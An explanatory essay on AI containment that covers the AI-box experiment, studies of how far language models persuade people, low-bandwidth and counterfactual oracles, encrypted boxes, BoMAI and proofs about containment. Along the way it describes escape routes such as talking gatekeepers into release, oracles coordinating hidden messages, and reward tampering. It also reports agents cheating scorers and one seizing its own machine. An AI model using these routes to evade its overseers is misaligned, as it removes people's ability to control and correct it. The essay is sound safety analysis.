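Researchers can read so little of what goes on inside a neural network that the gatekeepers of a boxed system have to judge it mainly by its output. A gatekeeper belongs to the rule-setting level, as the scorer does, because a gatekeeper can extend a test, grant a permission, connect the system to a network or end the confinement. Whatever changes the gatekeeper's mind can change the rules, so the system can influence the rules through the output the gatekeeper reads. The GenProg candidate that got a perfect score reached the rule-setting level by deleting files, but a system that talks to its gatekeeper can reach that level with words, even if the software has no flaws.

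People can act as gatekeepers without being called that. OpenAI's on-call responders did so when they saw no need to stop the flagged ExploitGym run, and nobody had tried to persuade them. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents tried to persuade outside developers who could approve code.

An evaluator's mind can also change without anyone planning it. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that Lemoine began to suspect while talking with the model that it was sentient, later decided that it was, and went public. Although LaMDA was far weaker than the models of 2026 and going public did not release it, an engineer assigned to evaluate it had become its advocate.

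### The AI-box experiment

The best-known test of a gatekeeper is a game that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. People kept suggesting to him that developers could seal an AI in hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. He would answer that a superhuman AI would talk the programmers into releasing it. When people replied that they could always say no, he offered to play the AI himself.

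The two players talk over a private text chat. One plays the AI, and the other plays a gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. Yudkowsky's published rules require the gatekeeper to keep talking for an agreed time, which was at least two hours in his own games. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

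The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. To win, the player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The game therefore leaves out the helpful advice that worried Vinge.

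Some of the rules help the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and it counts as real in the game. The AI player also makes up the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's source code, on the assumption that a superhuman system could falsify it. The gatekeeper may not consult friends.

Both players keep the conversation secret and report only who won, unless they agree otherwise. Yudkowsky did not want to face people who had read how one gatekeeper lost and were sure they would have answered differently. Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that the text of his games has never become public.

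Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more, against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he disliked who he became when he started to lose. He has disclosed nothing about his method except that it involved no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

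LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists 26 later trials by Justin Corwin, who set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. It reports that gatekeepers released Corwin in many trials but not all, and gives no count. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a LessWrong user called Datawitch describes being certain of victory and giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

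### What a game among volunteers can show

One release is enough to refute the claim that no gatekeeper would ever let the AI out. Yudkowsky designed his experiment to challenge that claim, and his policy was to play only people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine a superhuman AI persuading them. He seems to have relaxed this policy for the high-stakes games, since he thought those challengers were merely curious. The AI players' wins also show that people are bad at predicting how well they will resist persuasion. Datawitch spent the day before the game wondering which approach the AI player would try, and still expected to win.

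We can't estimate from these games how often gatekeepers would give way. Yudkowsky's five opponents were volunteers interested enough in the question to spend an evening on it, not a random sample of gatekeepers. Even with a random sample, his three wins out of five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Players may also be more likely to report a surprising loss than a dull win. One commenter under Datawitch's post, who had won as gatekeeper and never written it up, raised this possibility, and another described an easy win in about 2015.

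Because the logs are secret, even the wins are hard to interpret. Another commenter pointed out that a gatekeeper might have agreed to report a release that never happened, perhaps to make people take AI risk more seriously. The commenter suggested that a trusted third party read the logs and answer a few questions about them, which would rule out bribery or collusion without exposing a conversation that both players might find embarrassing. Publishing the full logs would change how gatekeepers play, because they would have a reputation to protect.

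Money seems to matter too, though five games are too few to be sure. Yudkowsky won both games with trivial stakes but only one of the three in which the gatekeeper stood to lose thousands. Two of Datawitch's commenters offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could get them to open the box. A gatekeeper with that much at risk has a reason to refuse that no argument made inside the game can remove. Somebody guarding a dangerous AI would also have a strong reason to refuse, which suggests that the low-stakes games make release look too easy. But a real system could also offer real benefits, and its keepers presumably built it to get them.

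The largest difference between these games and a real case is that every gatekeeper knew that nothing would get out, which made it easier to give in. Other differences considerably favored the gatekeeper. The AI player was only human, had a few hours instead of months, and could win only if the gatekeeper openly agreed to the release. A commenter compared the game to prisons, where inmates talk to staff all day and rarely escape, although another replied with several examples of escapes. Trained guards facing real consequences may well hold out against people of ordinary ability, but neither the prisons nor the games provide any evidence about a system that is much better at persuasion than people are.

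### How far language models move people

Researchers can now measure AI persuasion directly, with samples large enough to give a rate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant comparison with skilled humans, based on four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or a language model, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

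The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Professional canvassers moved opinion 6.9 points, and the models moved it 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p, and the model by about 21p.

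When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no lasting effect on donations. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods, which matters more for a gatekeeper. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

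These participants had a different task from a gatekeeper's. Nobody had told them whether they were talking to a machine, warned them about it or asked them to resist persuasion. Moving from 45 to 58 on a scale of agreement had no consequences for them, whereas releasing a system is a single deliberate act, usually against instructions and at risk to somebody's career. The participants did donate real money, but it came out of a £1 bonus.

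A model's effect on people's opinions can also differ from its effect on their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK and counted how many signed a real petition after talking to a model. In the second of their two experiments, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. A model's score on a test of changing opinions may therefore be a poor predictor of its ability to persuade a gatekeeper to release it.

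In the same experiments, the models changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, but they produced signatures mostly among people who already did. If this carries over to gatekeepers, which nobody has tested, an engineer who already thinks the system is probably safe and would like to see it in use is a greater concern than the sceptic in Yudkowsky's game. An average also hides the most persuadable people, which matters when many gatekeepers can each open the box, because containment fails if one of them gives way.

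### Changing the gatekeeper's job

Yudkowsky's rules let one person decide alone whether to release the AI, and few security engineers would design a box that way. His page lists alternatives he had not tried, including a committee of gatekeepers who must all agree. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of persuading any one person, and each person decides independently. If three people must all consent, the chance of release falls to 0.1%. But if any one of the three can open the box alone, the chance rises to 27%, so a committee helps only if the lock physically requires all of them.

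It is also hard to make committee members independent, because they read the same output, often work for the same employer and talk to one another. If there is a 5% chance that the system finds an argument that would convince all of them, adding members can't bring the risk below 5%. Choosing people with different backgrounds and interests helps for the same reason that Babcock and colleagues wanted dissimilar layers of software. Committees are also slow, so they can deliberate over one release but can't read every answer from a system that thousands of people use.

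Another arrangement is to deny the person who talks to the system the power to release it. Lemoine's case suggests a limit to this, since that person can still go to colleagues, managers or the press. The people who can release the system also need some way to learn about it. If they rely on the tester's report, the system can influence them indirectly, though a short factual report would leave out much of what made the conversation persuasive. If they ignore the report, the test is pointless because the system's behaviour has no effect on whether it is released. A developer could avoid this problem by deciding in advance to delete the system after testing, whatever it says, but would then have nothing to use or sell.

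A stricter remedy is to stop talking to the system. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests that past some level of intelligence, an untrusted system should not have two-way conversations with anyone, and that past a higher level, people should handle even its log files with great care. The persuasion research suggests this would only partly help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a fixed message from one, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, the researchers limited some models to replies of about 55 words, sent after a minute and a half. This removed the models' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching, but those debaters still moved opinion by almost ten points.

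Not talking to the AI at all sacrifices more than the other remedies do. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) describes a hypothetical in which researchers run an AI from an alien message on a computer on the moon, with bombs ready to end the experiment. The paper argues that running the AI without talking to it would bring no benefit, but that if researchers did talk to it, even the most disciplined project would employ people who go home after work with their own feelings about what they had heard. Limiting the AI to a few fixed answers, as in heavy containment, would be a compromise.

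An easier safeguard is to make the gatekeeper wait before deciding. A commenter on one of the lost games said that a real gatekeeper could answer any plausible argument by thinking about it overnight and asking other smart people, both of which Yudkowsky's rules prevent. Releases would be rare enough to allow a cooling-off period, and the effects in the persuasion studies faded, which gives some reason to expect it to work. But the period would have to be long, because more than a third of the effect in the 2025 experiments remained after a month. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

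All these remedies assume that a person reads the output, but METR's investigators had to have a language model read most of the Hugging Face transcripts. A gatekeeper in that position has to rely on one AI's account of another, and the AI giving the account may itself be open to influence.

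## Can a box be designed so that the system gains nothing by leaving?

Designers have tried two ways to give a gatekeeper less to resist. One is to let the system say very little, which limits how much it can affect the outside world, whatever its goal. The other is to let it write at length but arrange the scoring so that nothing it causes outside the box can raise its score. The system then has no reason to influence anyone, so the gatekeeper has nothing to resist.

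A narrow output can still contain a harmful answer. The argument that a system gains nothing by leaving holds only if the system pursues the score its designers intended and understands how they compute it. The ExploitGym agents, for example, misunderstood their scorer.

### How much can a few bits do?

An oracle is the natural system to narrow, because it produces only answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined various ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. Short answers leave an oracle less room to manipulate the people who read them.

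An answer of k bits picks out one of 2ᵏ possibilities, so 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,048,576. This limits how much the system can raise the risk of disaster by choosing its answer. Suppose the chance of disaster would be q if people acted on an answer picked at random. The worst single answer then has a chance of at most 2ᵏ × q, which it reaches when all the others are harmless. If q is one in a billion, a system with 20 bits can raise the risk to at most about one in a thousand. With 30 bits, the bound is above 1 and no longer limits the risk.

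The limit on the system's output restricts its control over people, but it doesn't make the chosen answer safe. If the question is whether to switch on a new reactor, the system needs only one bit to give a wrong "yes". The operators are safe only if they could accept the consequences of every answer on the list. They can check eight answers, but hardly the million or so that 20 bits allow, which would take about two years at one a minute without breaks.

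Accepting only correct answers doesn't remove the system's choice either. If 1,024 drug designs would all pass the same test, a system that picks one of them still has ten bits of choice, which it can use to select for side effects that the test doesn't measure.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible output would get it released, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can't give that output because it must choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. To allow more general answers, the paper suggests estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones, though nobody knows that length.

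Splitting a question between oracles can defeat a limit on message length. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they run the other. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message, and both gain when the message gets them released. A single oracle could also spread such a message over several answers, so the designers must score it on its next answer alone.

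Even then, the low-bandwidth oracle can affect its own score. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, it names the company whose shares will do best over the next week, and its score depends on where that company ranks. People hear the answer and buy the shares, so the oracle can score well by naming a company that the announcement itself will push up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Some subtle questions still qualify. For example, people could ask the oracle which research project to fund, fund its choice alongside a random one, and score the oracle on how much better its choice turns out.

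### Running the system under encryption

Limiting a system's answers does little if it can also signal through the computer's heat, radio emissions or workload. In 2010 Christiano proposed closing those channels with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting it. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes the ordinary use, in which a customer has somebody else's computer do complicated processing on private data without the computer's owner seeing any of it. Christiano's box would encrypt an AI in the same way, but to protect everyone else from it.

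The proposal has four steps:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's program, together with any information it needs, and run it in that form.
2. The AI writes an answer, which is also encrypted, and the operators destroy the AI.
3. An automatic checker examines the answer under the same encryption. The operators decrypt one bit, which shows whether the answer passed.
4. If the answer failed, nothing more comes out. In Christiano's example, a passing answer is the code of a new AI that the checker has certified as friendly. The operators run this AI, still under encryption, and decrypt only what it produces.

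While the first AI runs, nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish it from a harmless program of the same length. If it could affect its surroundings in any way that a computer could detect, that effect would distinguish the two programs, and the encryption would have failed. Unlike Lampson's method, the guarantee therefore covers channels that nobody has thought to list.

The homomorphic encryption schemes of 2010 were very inefficient, so a box built on them would be slow. One optimistic guess in the discussion that followed was that an ideal scheme might run ten times slower on 20 times as many processors, which is still 200 times the computing. The box's security also depends on a particular mathematical problem being hard to solve, and sceptics pointed out that people tend to break encryption schemes eventually. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes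 a later attempt, which began in September 2023. Perfect secrecy is a stronger guarantee because it would hold even against unlimited computing power.

Encryption also requires protecting the key and the checker. Somebody has to hold the key, and the equipment that uses it may leak it. The checker scores answers, so it would reward any answer that exploits a flaw in it, much as happened with GenProg's missing files. Reliable checkers exist for mathematical proofs, but nobody has one that can certify an AI as friendly. Christiano thought such a checker would probably be easier to build than a friendly AI.

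### Taking away the choice of answer

Christiano considered what to let out of such a box in a companion post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* He imagines a brilliant genie that hates humanity, in a bottle whose filter lets out only what the owner allows. The owner wants a proof of some theorem. Even a valid proof could contain a hidden threat or a manipulative message, so the filter checks the genie's answer and reports only whether it is a valid proof. The filter always reports after the same delay, so the genie can't signal through timing.

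The owner can still recover a whole proof by asking many questions, each to a new genie. The owner first asks for a proof one symbol long, then two, until a genie finds one. The owner then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0, then for one beginning with 00 or 01, and so on to the end. This takes about two questions per bit, though a more efficient version needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the genies could find, so no genie has picked it for its side effects.

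A genie can't fake a "yes", because the filter requires a proof. To discourage genies from pretending to fail, the owner frees each one that succeeds into a world where it can't affect ours, and destroys each one that fails. The scheme assumes that a genie cares most about being freed rather than destroyed.

Commenters objected that the genies could coordinate without communicating, since each can work out what others in the same position would do. Some could pretend to fail, accepting destruction, to steer the questions towards a proof containing a harmful message. Christiano argued that a genie that cared enough about its own fate would never do this, but he later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". In 2010 this worry was purely theoretical. Some ExploitGym agents have since made comparable sacrifices, although, unlike the genies, they could talk to one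 another.

Even if the genies behaved as the scheme requires, the owner would get only a typical correct answer. If most substances that cured a disease were also deadly, the procedure would probably return a deadly one.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows answers of any length. After the oracle answers, a random draw determines whether people see the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a score of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally there is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, in which no person ever sees the answer. It goes instead to an automatic checker, which later scores its accuracy against what happened in the world.

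Write F for the quantity in question, o for the oracle's forecast, and I for a number that is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. A suitable score is

−I × (F − o)²

The best forecast is then the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the forecast. A persuasive answer does not raise the oracle's score, because the score is already fixed at zero whenever people read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, because investors and customers reacted to the news. The table applies their rule to a company that would have earned 6.

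| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Score in that case | Profit if people read it | Score in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 6 | −3.24 | 8.88 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 6 | −20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle does best by forecasting 6. An ordinary oracle, scored on what happens after people read its answer, would do best by forecasting 10.5. That forecast comes true because people believe it, and it raises the company's profit by 75%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. Only the second copy affects the score, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

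This reasoning assumes that the oracle can't affect the random draw or the checker. During an erasure, the answer sits in a computer, perhaps for months, while the checker waits for the outcome. An answer that could corrupt the checker would earn a perfect score, so this part of the design needs a conventional sandbox with no gaps. The protection also fails if people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to another oracle and reading its answer, because the original oracle's score then depends on a world that an oracle has influenced.

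*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People then never lose a real answer, but they have to trust the system to plan with that model.

With real erasures, a counterfactual oracle is useful mainly for outcomes that a machine can measure. People who ask it whether a medical treatment works must be prepared to test the treatment even if they never see the answer. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if these happen 1% of the time, it needs about 100,000 questions to get a thousand scored examples.

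The larger limitation is that the forecasts can be wrong when people read them. In the table, people who read the forecast of 6 see a profit of 7.8, and in the experiment the forecasts became almost perfect for erased answers but stayed wrong for published ones. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, although anyone who asks a question expects to read the reply. This matters less for warnings, because somebody who asks how many people a flood will kill if nobody acts wants to know the death toll that the warning is meant to prevent.

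For other questions, Heitzig wants the oracle to take its own influence into account without using it. This is difficult because several answers may each come true if the oracle announces them. Suppose a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and investors will see the reply. An answer of 10% would scare them off and an answer of 90% would attract them, so either would prove right, and the oracle would decide the company's future by choosing between them.

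Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range of values set by a fixed mathematical rule. For simple probability questions, under a mild condition on how people react, the range runs from the probability if no answer were given to the value that repeated forecasting settles on. The same rule would give a range of 6 to 10.5 for the company in the table, since forecasts of 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on approach 10.5. The oracle no longer chooses among self-fulfilling answers, but the range still depends on its estimate of how people will react, which the method takes as given.

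### Locking the operator in with the system

For some tasks, such as proposing a research programme, a person has to read the answer before anyone can score it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore put that person inside the box. Their system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is "myopic" in that it acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode, a session with a time limit.

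A human operator sits in a sealed room with the system's screen. The system prints text, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the system gets zero reward for every remaining step, and the episode ends before the door opens. The next episode starts only when an operator initiates it and the door locks again.

The system can reach the outside world only through the operator, who can't act outside the room until the episode ends. By then the operator has given every reward the system is designed to maximize, so taking over the world would gain it nothing, even if it could work out exactly how. It might still try to gain power over the operator, but only inside the room.

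Cohen and colleagues propose sealing the computer and its operator in a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure in a vacuum rises unexpectedly, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up with the operator inside. They think the operator's job would be much less dangerous than coal mining, and that a country or a large company could afford the room.

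BoMAI starts with no knowledge of the world and could do harm by experimenting, so a human mentor chooses its actions for some whole episodes while it watches and learns. The greater its expected information gain, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control falls to zero in the long run. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better.

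### The reward in the computer's memory

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in the argument about the door. The operator's reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory. BoMAI might conclude that the stored number is what counts, and that somebody could change it after the episode. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into getting it changed. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this theory predicts the same rewards as the correct one, so experience can't rule it out, just as training in the maze couldn't separate doors from red things.

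Their solution is to make the dangerous theory less probable from the start. BoMAI plans using whichever model of the world it considers most probable. Before it has any evidence, it gives each model a weight proportional to

βˡ

where l is the amount of memory the model needs to work out what happens during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens has to keep track only of the room. A model in which outside events can change the current rewards has to keep track of those events too, which should take more memory. If it takes ten more units, a β of 0.1 makes that model ten billion times less probable at the start.

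A model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on anything the system's actions cause outside the room during that episode. According to the safety theorem, which relies on several assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

| Assumption | Its job in the argument | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
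| BoMAI's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true behaviour | Lets it learn to predict accurately | The list of hypotheses must be so vast that no real computer could run the algorithm |
| Any accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one | Lets the penalty remove dangerous models | The evidence is preliminary |
| Nobody tampers with the computer | Keeps the stored reward equal to the one the operator gave | An OpenAI agent took control of its own machine during training |
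| No information leaves the closed room | Prevents outside effects during an episode | Depends on physics and on perfect construction |
| The system cares only about the current episode | Makes later gains worthless | BoMAI's algorithm guarantees this, but ordinary training doesn't, and an inner optimiser could have longer-term goals |

The assumption about memory is the most unusual. Cohen and colleagues found that, across ten simple control tasks on a public leaderboard, successful programs for larger tasks tended to use larger neural networks. They present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. The result doesn't show that modelling a room and its surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone, particularly when the operator in the room is thinking about the outside.

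The theorem also doesn't specify when the safe period begins. A smaller β makes eventual safety more likely, but it also penalises the true model, which needs a lot of memory too, so the system may take longer to learn. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period should also be safe, because BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for a system that starts with no knowledge, but a language model would know about the outside world from its training before its first episode, and would only later learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

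BoMAI earns reward for convincing the operator, so its usefulness depends on whether the operator can tell a correct answer from one that is only convincing. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next, so that operators gradually become better judges. They don't regard deception as dangerous, since people can adjust the system until it works. This seems too relaxed for answers that people act on only once, such as a design for a more powerful AI. BoMAI would have no incentive to make the design harmful, but its incentive to make it safe would extend only as far as the operator could check.

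The system might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the system could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room.

### Training a predictor with no stake in the result

Cohen later worked with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on a system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier oracle research as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. The paper instead proposes to "train the AI within the box", so that the AI is very unlikely to develop preferences about the outside world.

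Its main component is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The predictor is trained on a fixed dataset and never rewarded for what happens after people read its answers, a condition called consequence-invariance. This rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's agents for finishing a task by cheating. The training data also distinguishes facts from things people say. If someone in a text begs to stay alive, the predictor should treat the words as evidence about that person and not learn to beg for its own survival.

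Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the odds of specified harms, compared with saying nothing. If the increase is above a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. A dangerous predictor would therefore have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor if they are extremely rare at the outset and training doesn't steer towards them. For example, if causing harm required 100 particular errors and an untrained predictor had an independent 50% chance of making each, only about one in 10³⁰ would make them all.

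Here the designers protect the score by leaving the outside world out of it, so they need no sealed room or erased answers. It is less clear whether anyone can build the system. Bengio and colleagues specify what labelling facts and claims must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for doing it. Their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also measures danger by what could be predicted from the available data, so it doesn't rule out hazards that the data doesn't reveal.

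Even an honest predictor affects the world through the people who use it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of Scientist AI, acknowledges that the system's forecasts may change the events they describe. Heitzig reports that the project currently relies on audited human judgement for the step the rule about ranges is meant to handle.

The predictor can also become part of an agent, but the safety proof then covers only the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. The predictor can forecast what the patch would do, but the surrounding system still needs independent checks and operational controls on the agent.

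## Has containment been proved impossible?

Cohen and colleagues proved that their sealed room eventually becomes safe, given a list of assumptions. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents a better-known theorem that seems to rule out all such designs. The proof is correct, but it establishes a narrower claim than the headline of the Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The announcement quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, as saying that the result "makes the containment algorithm unusable". Haider argues that the halting problem and other theoretical limits "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment".

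### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops. A program that counts down from ten and finishes at zero halts, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. For many other programs, it is hard to tell. Running a program shows whether it halts only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop a minute later or never.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. Suppose a checker could take the text of any program, always finish and always be right. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence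 alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. An author who looks up the entry and does the reverse will always make the catalogue wrong.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe containment with two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run otherwise. They then show that nobody can write Harm:

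1. Suppose that somebody has written Harm, and that it always finishes with the right answer.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world, so running it can't hurt anybody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then runs a routine that harms people.
4. If T halts, HaltHarm moves on to the harmful routine. If T never halts, HaltHarm never gets that far. It therefore does harm exactly when T halts.
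5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would now show whether T halts on I. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

Without an algorithm for Harm, there can be no exact algorithm for Control either. This argument concerns programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, that the state of the world can supply it with any input, and that its language contains at least one explicit operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem for such a machine.

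The same method shows that many questions besides harm are undecidable. Rice's theorem, from 1953, says that no procedure can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Even whether a program ever prints the letter X is undecidable. The theorem covers only behaviour, so a procedure can easily check whether a program's text is under a hundred lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that we may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, since displaying superintelligence is a property of behaviour. This seems too strong. No test can recognise superintelligence in every possible program, but people could still recognise it in a particular machine from what it had done, just as they can see that a program has printed an X.

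The theorem therefore shows that no single procedure can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless. Any procedure that tries will get some programs wrong or never finish with them. Such a procedure might still be right about every program anybody cares about. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this limit on their result, noting that people can often predict whether a particular program will halt and that approximate methods have made progress on other undecidable problems. At best, they say, we would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), called "such containment" impossible in principle, whereas the published abstract says "total containment".

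### Blocking whatever one cannot clear

Under the 2021 definition, a machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A box that blocks every harmful action fails this definition if it ever blocks a harmless one too, though few people guarding a dangerous machine would call that a failure of containment.

A set of three programs shows the difference. The harmful action is opening a safe.

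| Program | What it does | Correct verdict | Verdict of a cautious checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prints a greeting and stops | Run | Run |
| B | Opens the safe at once | Block | Block |
| C | Goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes | Depends on an unsolved problem | Block |

Program C, from Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, though no counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸. An exact checker has to settle the conjecture before giving a verdict on C. A cautious checker doesn't, because it blocks any program it can't clear. If the conjecture is true, the cautious checker will have blocked a harmless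 program, but containment holds whether or not the conjecture is true.

The correct list of verdicts for these three programs is either "run, block, run" or "run, block, block". Someone could have that list without contradicting the theorem, which rules out only a method that produces the right list for every set of programs.

A checker that is cautious in this sense needs a positive reason to allow a program, and a clean record isn't enough. Pérez-Acle ran C for up to a million steps and it passed every time, but it would have passed those runs even if a counterexample lies further on. A cautious checker can also handle checks that never finish by setting a deadline, so that any program it hasn't cleared within an hour stays blocked.

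Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that never clears a harmful program must also block at least one harmless program. Given such a checker, one can write a program that searches for evidence on which the checker would clear it, opens the safe if it finds any, and otherwise does nothing. If the checker cleared this program, the program would open the safe, and the checker would have cleared a harmful program. So the checker can never clear it, and the program never finds the evidence and does nothing. The program need only be slightly longer than the checker.

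The proof shows that a cautious checker must block some harmless programs, but not that any of those programs are useful. Measurements are needed to show how much a checker limits its users. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, using methods that gave a verdict only on firm evidence. The methods certified 98.2% of the programs under the rule about the safe and were never wrong.

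Verification is less successful with other rules and larger systems. Under a confidentiality rule, which requires that a program's published output not depend on a secret, the same methods certified only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. Pérez-Acle also tried a crude rule that admits a toy machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Linux already makes a similar trade-off. Its eBPF verifier admits extensions to the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

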